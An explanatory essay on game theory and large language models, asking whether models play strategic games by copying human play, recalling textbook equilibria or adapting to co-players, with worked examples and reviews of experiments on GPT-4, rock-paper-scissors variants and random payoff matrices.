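# Whether language models learn strategic play by imitating people or by adapting to co-players

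## Equilibrium, human play and how language models are trained

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's gain depends on what others choose. Its best-known prediction is the equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies and researchers now put these models into situations that game theorists study. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) mentions trading, supply chains and negotiation. Predicting what a model will do there requires a theory of play, and economists developed the existing theories with people in mind.

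Economists mostly defend equilibrium as the result of practice, not of players working it out in their heads. They argue that people who play a game many times adjust to one another until nobody wants to change strategy. Most of a language model's training involves no such adjustment, since it consists of predicting text that people have already written. This raises the suspicion that a language model plays as the writers of its training text would have, mistakes included.

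### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number, and higher is better. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) write a two-player game as a pair (A, u), where A is the set of action combinations and u = (u₁, u₂) gives each player's payoff for each combination. A player's co-players are the other players in the game, whether rivals or partners.

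In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Whither Game Theory* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2016), each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the co-players do. Defecting is the best response to a cooperator (3 rather than 2) and to a defector (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to defect.

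Exploitability measures how far a pattern of play is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others' play stayed the same. When both players cooperate, each could gain 1 by defecting, so exploitability is 2. When both defect, it is 0, as it is at any equilibrium.

Some games have equilibria in which players randomise. Suppose two players each pick A or B, and both get 1 if the picks differ and 0 if they match. This game has two equilibria in which one player picks A and the other picks B. In a third, each player tosses a fair coin to choose, which is a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities. A rational player who meets this game for the first time cannot know which equilibrium the co-player expects. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out more generally in *Learning and Equilibrium* that even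 if all players are rational and all of them know it, their expectations need not agree, so they need not play an equilibrium.

### Equilibrium as the result of learning

If reasoning alone does not lead players to equilibrium, the theory of learning in games offers another explanation, which is that they reach it by adjusting to co-players' past play. Each player tries to earn as much as possible while learning what the others do, without aiming for equilibrium, and the theorist studies where that process leads.

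Brown's model of 1951, fictitious play, is the simplest version. Each player starts with some weight on every action open to the co-player. After each round the player adds 1 to the weight of the action that the co-player has just taken. The player's belief that the co-player will next take action s is then

belief(s) = weight(s) / (sum of the weights on all the co-player's actions),

and the player takes a best response to that belief. After many rounds the beliefs are close to the observed frequencies.

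If play settles, it settles on an equilibrium. Once each player's action stops changing, the observed frequencies concentrate on those actions, so each player's belief about the co-player becomes correct. Since each player best-responds to that belief, each action is a best response to what the co-player actually does, which is the definition of equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine note in the 2016 essay that this result does not depend on the exact rule for forming beliefs, provided that players end up best-responding to the observed frequencies.

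Play need not settle, though. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 review repeats an example in the A-or-B game above. Both players begin with weight 1 on A and about 1.41 on B, so each expects B and picks A. The weights are then 2 on A and 1.41 on B, so each expects A and picks B, and they keep alternating together forever. Over time each plays A half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they match in every round and earn nothing. Fictitious play converges to equilibrium only in some classes of games, as Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge.

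The justification also has conditions. Players have to play many times, though their co-players can be strangers drawn at random from a large population. Players also need feedback. In fictitious play, a player knows its own payoffs and sees what the co-player did. In a simpler family of models, which economists borrowed from psychology and call reinforcement learning, a player only needs to see the payoff from its own action, and it repeats actions that gave high payoffs. Finally, players have to change what they do in response to what these particular co-players did.

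Learners can settle on the wrong strategy when feedback is missing. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of the American central bank in the 1960s. If the bank wrongly believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, it keeps inflation high and never observes what low inflation would have done, so nothing it sees contradicts its belief. Fudenberg and Levine call this a self-confirming equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

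Their list of routes to equilibrium includes imitation, by which they mean players copying others in the same game, so that an action spreads when it does well. A language model trained to reproduce existing text imitates in a different sense, because its training doesn't favour the actions that earned more.

### Models of people who have not yet learned

Economists have separate models for first encounters. In an equilibrium, players best-respond to their beliefs, and their beliefs about co-players are correct. Behavioral models, which researchers fit to how people actually play, usually relax one of these two assumptions.

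Quantal response relaxes the best response. Better actions are more likely, but worse ones still occur, and a mistake becomes rarer as it becomes more expensive. In the usual logit form, which Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, set out, the probability of action a is

P(a) = exp[λ · u(a)] / Σ exp[λ · u(b)],

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over every available action b. The parameter λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches an exact best response. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always pays exactly 1 more than cooperating. A player with λ = 1 therefore cooperates about 27% of the time, and one with λ = 5 less than 1% of the time. The size of λ depends on the units of payoff. Double every payoff in the game and the player with λ = 1 cooperates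 only 12% of the time, so a precision estimated on one scale of payoffs does not carry over to another.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every player responds in this noisy way to the noisy play of the others. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that the formula gives each player's probabilities when the co-players' probabilities are put into it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from defecting is 1 higher than the payoff from cooperating whatever the co-player does, so at λ = 1 each player cooperates 27% of the time. As the noise shrinks, QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. If players follow fictitious play but respond noisily, their play can settle only at a QRE.

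Level-k models keep the best response and relax the correct beliefs. A level-0 player does not reason about others at all, and the usual assumption is that such a player picks at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and in general

action(k) = best response to action(k − 1).

Level-k reasoning goes back to Nagel (1995), *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, and to work by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson from the same years. Stahl and Wilson's version adds quantal response. Their level-1 player responds noisily to random play, with precision λ₁. Their level-2 player responds with precision λ₂ to what it believes a level-1 player would do, though it may misjudge that player's precision. The model's five parameters are λ₁, λ₂, the level-1 precision that the level-2 player assumes, and the shares of the population at levels 1 and 2.

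The cognitive hierarchy of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changes one thing in level-k. A player who takes k steps of reasoning best-responds to a mixture of all lower steps instead of only the step just below. If f(h) is the share of players who take h steps, the step-k player believes that the share of co-players at step h is

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k.

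Camerer and colleagues take f to be a Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, which is determined entirely by τ, the average number of steps. They recommend τ = 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate τ to be between 0.51 and 0.59, using ten datasets on two-player games.

Level-k and quantal response models explain cooperation differently even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In level-k models, every player at level 1 or above defects, so only level-0 players can cooperate. In quantal response models, every player cooperates occasionally. Unlike equilibrium, both kinds of model have free parameters, so they can fit old data without predicting new data. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore fitted each model to one part of their data and scored it on the rest. Equilibrium did worse than the behavioral models, and Stahl and Wilson's combination of level-k and quantal response did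 best of the established ones.

### The two-thirds guessing game

Studies of both people and language models often use one game because it separates the theories clearly. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick above 67, since two-thirds of the average can never exceed that. If nobody does, nobody should pick above 45 either. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit towards 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

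In the level-k model, level 0 picks at random, which averages 50, level 1 guesses two-thirds of 50, and level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. Guesses in the cognitive hierarchy model start the same way but then fall more slowly. Kader and Lee calculate that, at τ = 1.5, a step-2 player expects 40% of co-players to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Those co-players' guesses average 40, so the step-2 player guesses 26.7.

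| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| Without limit | 0 | about 22 |

A level-k player who reasons far enough reaches the equilibrium, but a cognitive-hierarchy player never does, because they always allow for co-players who do not reason.

Nagel ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four groups. Each group played four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks a round, and players saw all the numbers and their average after each round. The average first guess was 36.73. Nobody picked 0, only 6% picked a number below 10, and almost half the guesses fell near level 1 or level 2. Given what the others did, the best guess was about 25, so a player who chose the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost.

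The guesses then fell, and by the fourth round the groups' averages were between 3.2 and 16.7. Nagel's data suggest that people's starting point moved while the depth of their reasoning stayed about the same. If the previous round's average replaces 50 as the starting point, the most common guess stayed about two steps below it in every later round. Nagel's explanation is that people adjusted their guesses in the direction that would have been better in the previous round. Averaged over the groups, 73% of the adjustments by players who had just lost fit this explanation. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, do find some deepening. Among 394 students who played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, more reasoned at level 2 in the last game than in the first. On either account, the change came from experience with co-players.

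Equilibrium therefore tends to predict worst when people play a game for the first time. The argument from learning gives no reason to expect equilibrium before players have learned, and in the first round they have met nobody and received no feedback. Fudenberg and Levine cite guessing games of this sort as a case where equilibrium predicts poorly because people lack the time to learn. In an exception described by Camerer and colleagues, firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market of known size, and the number of entrants is close to the equilibrium prediction on the first try. The cognitive hierarchy model accounts for this result too, without assuming that anybody reasoned their way to the equilibrium.

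A language model that receives the rules of a game and returns one answer is playing a first round of this kind. It plays that round with what it learned in training, which happens in stages.

### The stages of training and where a co-player appears

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the text that a model learns from. Developers take a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the model's parameters so that at each point it gives a higher probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text contains a report of a guessing game in which somebody wrote 33. Training raises the probability of 33 after those words, whether 33 won or lost. The model has no co-player, because the text was complete before training began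 and does not react to the model's predictions. Pretraining somewhat resembles fictitious play, since past frequencies shape a forecast in both, but a player in fictitious play then best-responds to the forecast and meets a co-player who has done the same, while pretraining involves only the forecast. This stage produces a base model, and everything that developers do afterwards is called post-training.

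Instruction tuning is usually the next stage. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. To make it answer, developers train it on examples of requests with good replies, written by people or generated by another model. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a smaller and more selective body of text. It can learn from these examples that a request to play a game calls for a number and an explanation, but it still has no co-player and receives no payoff for its number.

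In preference training, people compare two or more replies to the same request and mark the one they like better, though sometimes a second model does the comparing. Developers then adjust the model to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. They often use a separate reward model that learns to predict the raters' judgments, and commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This is the first stage of training in which something reacts to the model's own output. A model can learn to please raters, so they could loosely be called co-players, but they are judging a piece of writing. If the reply concerns the guessing game, the reward depends on whether the reply reads as sensible, not on whether its number would have won against a group of guessers.

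Reinforcement learning, as used for recent models, rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. The model produces many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained in this way to write out long reasoning before it answers. Kader and Lee regard this training as the likeliest reason why the reasoning models they tested differ from ordinary ones in strategic games. They add that developers may train later models on the output of reasoning models without labelling them as reasoning models, so the two groups are no longer clearly separate. As in the economists' reinforcement learning, rewarded actions become more frequent. But the answer to a mathematics problem does not change as the model gets better at solving it, so this stage ordinarily has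 feedback and repetition but no co-player.

Self-play, in which a model plays a game against copies of itself and receives a reward for the outcome, is the exception. The model meets a co-player many times, gets feedback on payoffs, and adjusts to a co-player that is adjusting too. The argument from learning requires these conditions, though here too play may cycle and never settle. Training in which several different models negotiate or compete would also meet these conditions. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training environments, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this training, if any, most commercial models received.

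When such a model names a number in the guessing game, there are at least three possible explanations. Pretraining may have taught it to imitate how people play, in which case level-k and quantal response should predict its choices better than equilibrium does. It may be repeating the textbook answer to a famous game, which is 0. Or reinforcement learning may have replaced much of what it copied with a more general ability to work out good actions. The question is which explanation best fits the strategic play of language models, and for which models and games.

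## The case that pretraining copies human play

The view that language models play as people do rests on how pretraining works. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model minimises its pretraining penalty by giving each continuation the probability with which people wrote it in that context.
2. The training text records and describes many choices that people made in strategic situations.
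3. No co-player reacts to the model during pretraining, so the training does not favour choices that would have earned more.
4. A pretrained model therefore has the dispositions of the people who wrote the text, along with their limits.

The claim about the penalty is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 30% of the people who report a guess in the two-thirds game wrote 33, and that the model gives 33 the probability p. Its average penalty is

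−0.3 · log(p) − 0.7 · log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.3. There the penalty is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.64 at p = 0.9. The prize appears nowhere in the formula, so a model that moved probability from 33 to the winning number would pay a higher penalty for doing so.

The relevant frequencies are how often people make each move in the same context. A reader's comment on the essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who describes the training objective as Bayes-optimal inference about the training text, given what came before.

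Wright and Leyton-Brown note that even professional game theorists often depart from equilibrium in one-shot play, so a model that copied their choices would too. It could come closer to equilibrium by repeating the solutions that game theorists publish, but it would then be recalling written theory rather than imitating play.

### Early evidence that human habits carry over

In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) tested 19 open models, the largest with over 10 billion parameters. They first offered each model three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points and measured how likely it was to call each one the best. Only a handful of models rated the options in line with their points. The researchers then gave four of these models two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a low-stakes one in which two roommates share an air conditioner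 and a high-stakes one in which two people share a life-support system. Solar, Mistral and Llama-2 strongly preferred to cooperate when the stakes were low, and all four models leaned towards self-interest when the stakes were high. People showed the same pattern in a large Tokyo study that Roberts and colleagues use for comparison.

This is weak evidence for imitation of play. The two versions differ in story as well as stakes, so a model could be responding to the words "life support" without weighing any payoff. The preference for higher-valued options also proved brittle in Llama-2 and in the fourth model, Gemma, when Roberts and colleagues randomly switched off parts of each network.

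In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested more directly where a model's biases come from. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, repeating each training run three times with different random seeds. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). The models' biases grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data, which suggests that pretraining shapes these biases more than instruction data does. Llama-2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned showed the same grouping.

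The experiment tests biases in choices that one person makes alone, so it does not test play against anybody. One of its results is also hard to explain by simple copying. A score of 0 means no bias, a positive score means the bias that people show, and a negative score means the reverse. On three biases that Itzhak and colleagues examined closely, both base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09, and large scores appeared only after instruction tuning. One of the three is the human tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32, the reverse of the human bias. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out. If so, a base model can have human habits that don't show in its answers.

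### A theorem that connects text prediction to quantal response

Neither experiment explains why predicting text should lead to the kind of noisy choices that behavioral models describe. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest formal explanation. It studies a decision repeated over many rounds. In each round every action has a loss, where lower is better, and the player sees the losses of all the actions after choosing. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action over the same rounds.

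In its simplest form, the imitation argument is that if a model's probabilities for each choice stay within some small ε of the frequencies in its training data, then its regret per round differs from that of the people behind the data by at most an amount proportional to ε. This does not establish how those people play.

Theorem 4.1 fills that gap with an assumption about how the text was produced. A person faces a decision and knows the true loss z(a) of each action a. The text contains only t noisy observations of these losses, followed by the action the person took. Park and colleagues give the example of a text that reports how often somebody clicked on each of three films and then which film that person named as their favourite in a survey. The clicks are imperfect evidence of the person's taste, while the survey answer reflects it directly.

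The theorem assumes that, separately for each action,

- z(a) comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²,
- each observation equals z(a) plus normal noise, also with variance σ²,
- the action in the text is the one with the lowest z(a).

A model that matches the distribution of such texts must give each action the probability that it has the lowest true loss, given the observations. Let S(a) be the sum of the t observed losses of action a. The standard rule for updating a normal distribution then gives

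z(a) given the observations: mean S(a)/(t + 1), variance σ²/(t + 1).

The t + 1 arises because the prior counts as one more observation, with value 0. So a draw of z(a) from this distribution is

S(a)/(t + 1) + σ · e(a)/√(t + 1),

where e(a) is standard normal noise. Multiplying every action's value by t + 1 does not change which one is lowest. The model therefore chooses each action with the probability that

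S(a) + σ√(t + 1) · e(a)

is the lowest of all. This is a quantal response to the summed losses. It uses normal noise where the logit form uses noise of a slightly different shape, and the noise scale σ√(t + 1) does the opposite job to the precision λ: the larger it is, the more random the choice.

In an example with two actions, σ = 1 and three observations of each action, the summed losses are 2 and 4 and the noise scale is √4 = 2. The difference between two independent noise terms of that scale has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.83. The first action comes out lowest with a probability of about 0.76, which is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 2/2.83 = 0.71. The model therefore picks the first action roughly three times in four, although the person in the text would have picked the better one every time.

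Responding noisily to summed losses is very close to fictitious play with noise, because summed losses rank actions in the same order as their average payoffs against the co-player's past moves. So a model that never had a co-player in training can still adjust to one during a game if the prompt lists the earlier rounds. Park and colleagues prove that a player who responds this way has regret per round that shrinks towards zero for any sequence of losses. When every player in a repeated game has this property, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have gained by sticking to one fixed action throughout. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, but it excludes the endless matching of the two fictitious players in the A-or-B game, because either would have earned more by always picking A.

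### The test on GPT-4

Park and colleagues tested whether the theorem describes GPT-4, a 2023 model. In each round, GPT-4 gave a probability for every action and then saw the loss for each one. Park and colleagues estimated one number, σ, from half of their data and used it to predict GPT-4's regret on the other half. The predictions were close for random losses and for losses that followed a steady or periodic trend.

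They then tried harder sequences, including a standard trap for players who always choose the action with the lowest total loss so far. After the first round, the actions take turns losing 10 and 0, and the one with the lower total is always about to lose 10. GPT-4 detected the alternation and did well. It therefore used the order of the losses, which the theorem's player ignores because it responds only to totals.

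GPT-4 did badly on two other sequences. In one, the actions again alternated, but one cost a random amount between 9 and 10 while the other's cost shrank over the rounds. In the other, the action GPT-4 had just made more likely always cost 10 and the alternative cost nothing. Park and colleagues could not rule out that its regret on these sequences grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The theorem guarantees its player low regret on every sequence, so these failures are evidence against it as a description of GPT-4. Giving the fitted model a separate noise level for every round did not solve the problem. Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can behave like a quantal responder but doesn't always do so.

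The successful predictions are also modest evidence. Park and colleagues compared regret, and two players can have the same regret while choosing differently in many rounds. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4's post-training, so a good fit cannot show that pretraining produced the behavior. In one case, GPT-4 gave action 1 a 20% chance even though action 0 had earned more in all five rounds so far, explaining that this would keep its opponent guessing. People give the same reason for randomising in games of bluff. A stated reason need not be the cause of a choice, but this one suggests something other than the theorem's noise, because it does not involve uncertainty about which action is better.

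### Ignorance and copied error

The theorem supports the imitation view less than it first appears to. It assumes that people make no mistakes, so the text always ends with the best action for the true losses. The only noise arises because the model sees three imperfect observations, whereas the person knew z. The theorem therefore leaves out human error, which a model should inherit according to the imitation argument.

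The difference matters once there is more evidence. Suppose that the writers did make mistakes, and that each chose between the two actions by logit quantal response to the true losses with λ = 1. A model that matched this text would reproduce the writers' errors on top of its own uncertainty. With the observed losses averaging two-thirds for the first action and four-thirds for the second, as in the case above, the two kinds of text lead to these probabilities of choosing the first action:

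| Observations of each action | Writers always choose the best action | Writers respond noisily, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.66 |

As observations accumulate, a model that copies perfect writers becomes nearly certain, while one that copies fallible writers never gets past about two-thirds certainty, because the writers wouldn't either. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving a model more and more evidence about the same pair of actions and checking whether its choices keep becoming more consistent.

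Economists often defend quantal response, as Park and colleagues do here, by arguing that people act sensibly on tastes and circumstances the researcher cannot see, so their choices only look noisy. But this reading makes the noise depend on what the prompt leaves out. If the prompt states every payoff and the co-player's move is already known, little remains uncertain. The theorem's player should then choose the best action almost always, while a copy of fallible people would keep making their mistakes.

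The theorem also does not explain how people play a first round. With no observations, every sum is 0, so the player picks at random. In the guessing game this is level-0 play, but real people's first guesses are lower on average. The theorem leaves out level-k reasoning about co-players because its training texts describe people deciding alone. Any support it gives to behavioral models is for quantal response.

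Park and colleagues acknowledge that real training text may lack the optimal labels they assume. They also show that the bell-shaped prior can be relaxed considerably. The assumption about labels is the weak point, but the general argument does not depend on it, because premises 1 to 3 lead to the conclusion whatever mix of good and bad choices people wrote down.

### Three objections to the general argument

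Most writing about strategic situations describes play rather than recording it. A memoir of a negotiation gives the offer that worked, and a newspaper interviews the winner. If winning moves are published more often than losing ones, a model that matched the text perfectly would play better than the average person. A model trained only on reports of the winners in the first round of Nagel's guessing game, for example, would learn to guess well below the average. Descriptions can also mislead in the other direction, when they report what people think they ought to have done.

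A defender of the imitation view can answer that records of actual play also exist, such as poker hands that players post online, auction results and chat logs in which people haggle. And when a prompt reads like the transcript of an experiment, the likely continuation is what such a transcript would contain. This answer works for games that leave written records. But hardly anybody publishes the salary at which they would have walked out of a negotiation, and for such choices the imitation view should predict only that models play the way people write about playing.

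Context raises a different difficulty, because the people who wrote the text were not all alike. The probability of a guess in a given context is

P(guess | context) = Σ P(type of writer | context) · P(guess | type of writer).

If the training text contained only students, who guess 33, and theorists, who write 0, the model should nearly always continue a page of student chat with 33 and a page about common knowledge of rationality with 0. Both continuations would match the text equally well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this fact in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account of AI assistants, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, both real and fictional, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. So the player that answers in an experiment might be a careful expert or a schemer from a novel.

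This is consistent with the premises, which concern human continuations in a given context, but it weakens the conclusion as a prediction. Some people play near equilibrium and others play at random, so the view can fail a test only if its defenders specify beforehand which people a prompt should lead the model to imitate.

Predicting text can also take more skill than any of its writers had, which is one reason to avoid the word "imitation". Suppose a newspaper runs a guessing game and prints the winning number. To predict that number well, a model has to estimate what the whole crowd guessed, which most entrants failed to do. But where the text continues with a single entrant's guess, the training penalty is lowest for a model that reproduces the frequencies of the entrants' guesses, including the bad ones. An experimenter's prompt that asks a model to play and to win falls somewhere between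 these two kinds of text, and the training objective does not determine which kind the model will treat it as.

The third objection is that training without a co-player doesn't imply human limits in play, because the people whose writing the model learns from had co-players. Many of them had spent years adjusting to others before they wrote anything down, and some of their habits were already best responses to the habits around them. For example, drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road, and any driver who switched sides would do worse. A model that copies such a habit plays an equilibrium strategy without having adapted to anybody. Guesses in Nagel's experiment fell as the rounds went on, so a model trained on text by experienced players would learn much lower numbers than one trained on text by beginners.

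This seems to be the most serious objection, because one can accept every premise and still avoid the conclusion. It has limits, though. A habit suits the game in which it developed, so a model given a new game, or an old one in unfamiliar words, has no habit to copy. The habit is also a best response to people, so it can lose against other models that play differently. And people can settle on a bad strategy when they never see the alternative, as Fudenberg and Levine's central bank did. A model that learned from that bank's memos would copy its mistaken belief along with its policy. Second-hand equilibrium therefore predicts near-equilibrium play in games that people have played often, with human errors returning in games they have not.

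### What the imitation view predicts

Copying people and computing an equilibrium can predict different play in games with a mixed equilibrium. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the sides match, and the co-player gets 1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If the matcher's payoff for matching on heads rises from 1 to 4, the matcher still shows heads half the time in equilibrium, because the co-player could exploit any other frequency. The co-player now shows heads only 20% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, players favor the option with the higher expected payoff but don't always choose it, and the matcher shows heads about 72% of the time. If people behave this way, a model that copies them should also show heads more often when its own payoff for matching on heads rises, while a model that computes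 the Nash equilibrium should still show heads half the time.

Premise 1 concerns a whole distribution, so a thousand answers to the same guessing-game prompt should also vary as a thousand people's answers do, with the same clusters near level 1 and level 2. An average close to the human average would not be enough. The prediction applies when the program samples each token with the probability the model gives it. Users often choose a setting that makes the most likely tokens even more likely, which narrows the spread for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

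If models learn human play in pretraining, then base models should play most like people, and each later stage of training should leave their play unchanged or make it less human. The near-zero bias scores of the base models in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues make the simple form of this claim doubtful. A fair test has to give the base model a text that naturally continues with somebody's choice, because the model may not treat a bare question as a game.

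The last prediction is about co-players that the model cannot see. If a model that copies students plays a guessing game against students, a guess of 22 will do reasonably well. If copies of the model then replace the students and the prompt stays the same, the copies will still guess 22, although the best guess is now closer to 15. Any program that receives the same prompt behaves the same way, whoever the co-players are, so testing the rival views requires comparing models with different training histories. Self-play would have pushed a model towards guesses that win against its own copies, while pretraining pushes an imitator only towards the guesses that people wrote.

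Defenders of imitation disagree about how a model will play once it can see what its co-players did. People adjust over the rounds, so a faithful copy of people should adjust too, as does the player in the theorem by Park and colleagues. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes instead that a model retrieves one level of reasoning for a type of game and uses it in every round. If a model's play stayed the same while people's play changed, that would fit Teo's hypothesis and count against the stronger claim that pretraining copies how people learn as well as how they first play.

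## The case that models recall written game theory

A model's training text includes writing about games as well as records of play. Textbooks give the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, lecturers post solved exercises, and economists publish reports like Nagel's, which contain both people's guesses and the theoretical answer. A model that matches this text may therefore imitate what people write about a game instead of how they play it. If a prompt reads like an exam question, the most likely continuation is the textbook answer.

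The recall view accepts the premises of the imitation argument, but holds that the model imitates theorists explaining a game rather than people playing it. If so, a model should choose the equilibrium in famous games and fail to do so in unfamiliar ones. Imitating human play would not produce this pattern, because people usually miss the equilibrium of a famous game too when they first play it. Learning through play would not produce it either. Players who learn from experience should do best in the games they have played most, and those are seldom textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which many books explain but few people have played repeatedly for money.

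### A famous game with a changed payoff

One way to test the recall view is to change a famous game so that the printed answer becomes wrong. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with rock-paper-scissors. Normally the loser pays the winner 1, and the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. They raised the stake to 3 when Paper meets Rock and left the other stakes at 1. If the co-player picks Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the expected payoffs are

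- Rock: s − 3p
- Paper: 3r − s
- Scissors: p − r.

The game treats both players alike, so at equilibrium neither can expect to gain and all three payoffs are 0. That gives p = r and s = 3p, or 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors. The payoffs for Scissors did not change, but players need more of it to stop each other from playing Paper too often. The other accounts of play lead to different numbers:

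| Account | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the usual answer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nash equilibrium | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Level-1 player | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 17% | 39% | 44% |

Many of the models played Rock, Paper and Scissors about a third of the time each, as recall predicts. They would give up an average of two-thirds of a point per round this way against a co-player who always played Paper. The stronger models, mainly from Anthropic's Claude family, adapted better and earned more from predictable programmed co-players.

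The result has two weaknesses as evidence for recall. A player with a precision of 0 would also play uniformly, so the result can't distinguish a confused model from one reciting the usual answer. Georgousis and colleagues also capped replies at 50 tokens, which left little room to work out a new equilibrium in writing.

Their prisoner's dilemma experiment is harder to interpret. In the standard game, most of the models cooperated with one another in nearly all of the 16 rounds. Defecting is the equilibrium of a single round, but much of the writing on repeated play recommends cooperating with a co-player who cooperates. A defender of the recall view could therefore claim either cooperation or defection as support unless they say beforehand which written answer they expect.

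Georgousis and colleagues then changed the payoffs to those of a stag hunt, in which two cooperators get 6 each and a lone defector gets 4, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Many models moved from defecting towards cooperating, although Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 stayed cautious. Models that had already cooperated with each other may not have responded to the new payoffs. When only the names of the actions changed, the stronger models played much as before and Mistral Large became more erratic. The renaming comparison needs caution because its results table contains scores of 96 for models playing their own copies, which over 16 rounds is 6 points a round, the reward for mutual cooperation under the stag hunt payoffs.

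### Payoff matrices without names

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced famous games with square tables of random whole numbers from −9 to 9. Each number is what one player wins from the other. The model received only the table and had to return a mixed strategy for each player. Most of their results come from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

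They scored each answer by its exploitability, the total the players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current strategy. They divided this by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the table and counted anything below 0.10 as a success. In a game of heads or tails where the loser pays the winner 1, for example, the gap is 2 and the divisor is 4. If both players show heads 59% of the time, their exploitability is 0.36, so the answer scores 0.09 and succeeds. At 61%, it scores 0.11 and fails.

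The model answered each game four times, and the headline figures count a game as solved if the best of the four answers passed. Nie and colleagues also report how often the first answer passed. They tested 50 games of each size:

| Success rate | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training, best of four | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| The same, with three worked examples in the prompt | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
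| Simple rule: choose the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on solver's answers, best of four | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on solver's answers, first answer | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Trained on exploitability, best of four | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
| Trained on exploitability, first answer | 77% | 50% | 21% | 7% |

Before the extra training, the model solved one 5×5 game in 50. It also did worse than the simple rule on 2×2 games, even though neither player needs to randomise in about two-thirds of random games of that size. Worked examples lowered its score on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues think the examples led the model to match a template instead of calculating.

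These scores alone do not separate recall from imitation of human play, because few people could write down the equilibrium of a 5×5 table at sight either. The contrast with famous games favours recall, but the evidence on famous games is thin. Nie and colleagues report perfect accuracy on textbook games but do not list results game by game. Textbook games may also be easier, since most are small and many have an equilibrium without randomising. Showing a model the same table with and without its famous name would be a fairer test.

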